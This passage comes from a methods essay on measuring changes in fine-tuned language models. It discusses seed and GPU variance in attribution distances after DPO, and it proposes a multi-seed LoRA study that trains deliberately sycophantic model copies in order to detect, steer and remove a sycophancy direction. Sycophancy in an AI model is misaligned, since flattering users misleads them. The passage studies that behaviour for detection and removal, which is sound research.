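Comparing two kinds of training needs fewer runs. Chen and colleagues also trained four models with DPO, and all four were closer to the base than any of the four trained on example answers. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate the distances completely, so a complete separation would happen by chance one time in 35.

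Recomputing the links on a different type of GPU changed the distance by about as much as changing the seed did. Chen and colleagues first reported that longer DPO training changed the model more clearly, but withdrew that claim after repeating all the measurements on one type of GPU.

A reproducible change also doesn't prove that the model works differently. On average, disrupting features that appeared only in the fine-tuned model's links affected its output 12 times as much as disrupting random features. But relative to features that appeared only in the base model's links, these new features were less important in the fine-tuned model than in the base model.

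### A study of sycophancy across seeds

A study that could support all four claims would vary the initialization seed and the data-order seed separately. With LoRA, it could go as follows:

1. Choose five initialization seeds and four data orders, and train a sycophantic copy with each of the 20 combinations.
2. Use the same combinations to train honest copies on the same questions and in the same format, as well as copies with another trait, such as formality.
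3. Check that the sycophantic copies behave alike, prompt by prompt, before comparing their directions.
4. Extract a direction from each copy using the same prompts, layer and hardware. Repeat this with separate examples to measure the extraction noise.
5. Compare the directions with those for the other trait and with random subspaces of the same size. Use activations on identical text for the noise floor, because weight distance is a poor one when A varies.
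6. Choose the direction, layer and detection threshold using copies from four initialization seeds. Then test detection, steering and removal on copies from the fifth, and repeat until each seed has been the test seed once.

The 20 sycophantic copies give 30 pairs that share an initialization but not a data order, 40 that share a data order but not an initialization, and 120 that share neither. If the cosines are high for pairs that share an initialization and low for the rest, most of the disagreement comes from the initialization.

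Holding out a whole initialization seed prevents the problem in Paul's experiment. If copies with the same A matrix appeared in both the training and test sets, a detector could succeed by recognizing that matrix. Including honest copies with the same seeds also helps, because a detector then cannot use the starting values to tell the two groups apart.

The analysis should also treat the initialization seeds as the independent units. Four copies with the same A matrix may succeed or fail together, so 20 copies provide only five independent tests of whether a result holds for a new initialization. The researchers could average the results for each initialization and check whether the sycophancy direction outperforms the random directions in all five. If the sycophancy and random directions were equally likely to do better, this would happen one time in 32. The repeated choice of directions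 in step 6 makes these tests overlap somewhat, so a final check on new seeds would be cleaner.

The researchers would also need to repeat part of the study with answers from another language model, so that they could separate sycophancy from the wording of one data set. With full fine-tuning, only the data order would vary, and each order would count as one run.

A team with only four runs can still test its direction on unseen seeds by finding the direction in three copies, testing it on the fourth, and repeating this until each copy has been held out once. It should report the four results separately, alongside those for honest copies, rather than one average cosine with an error bar based on six pairs.
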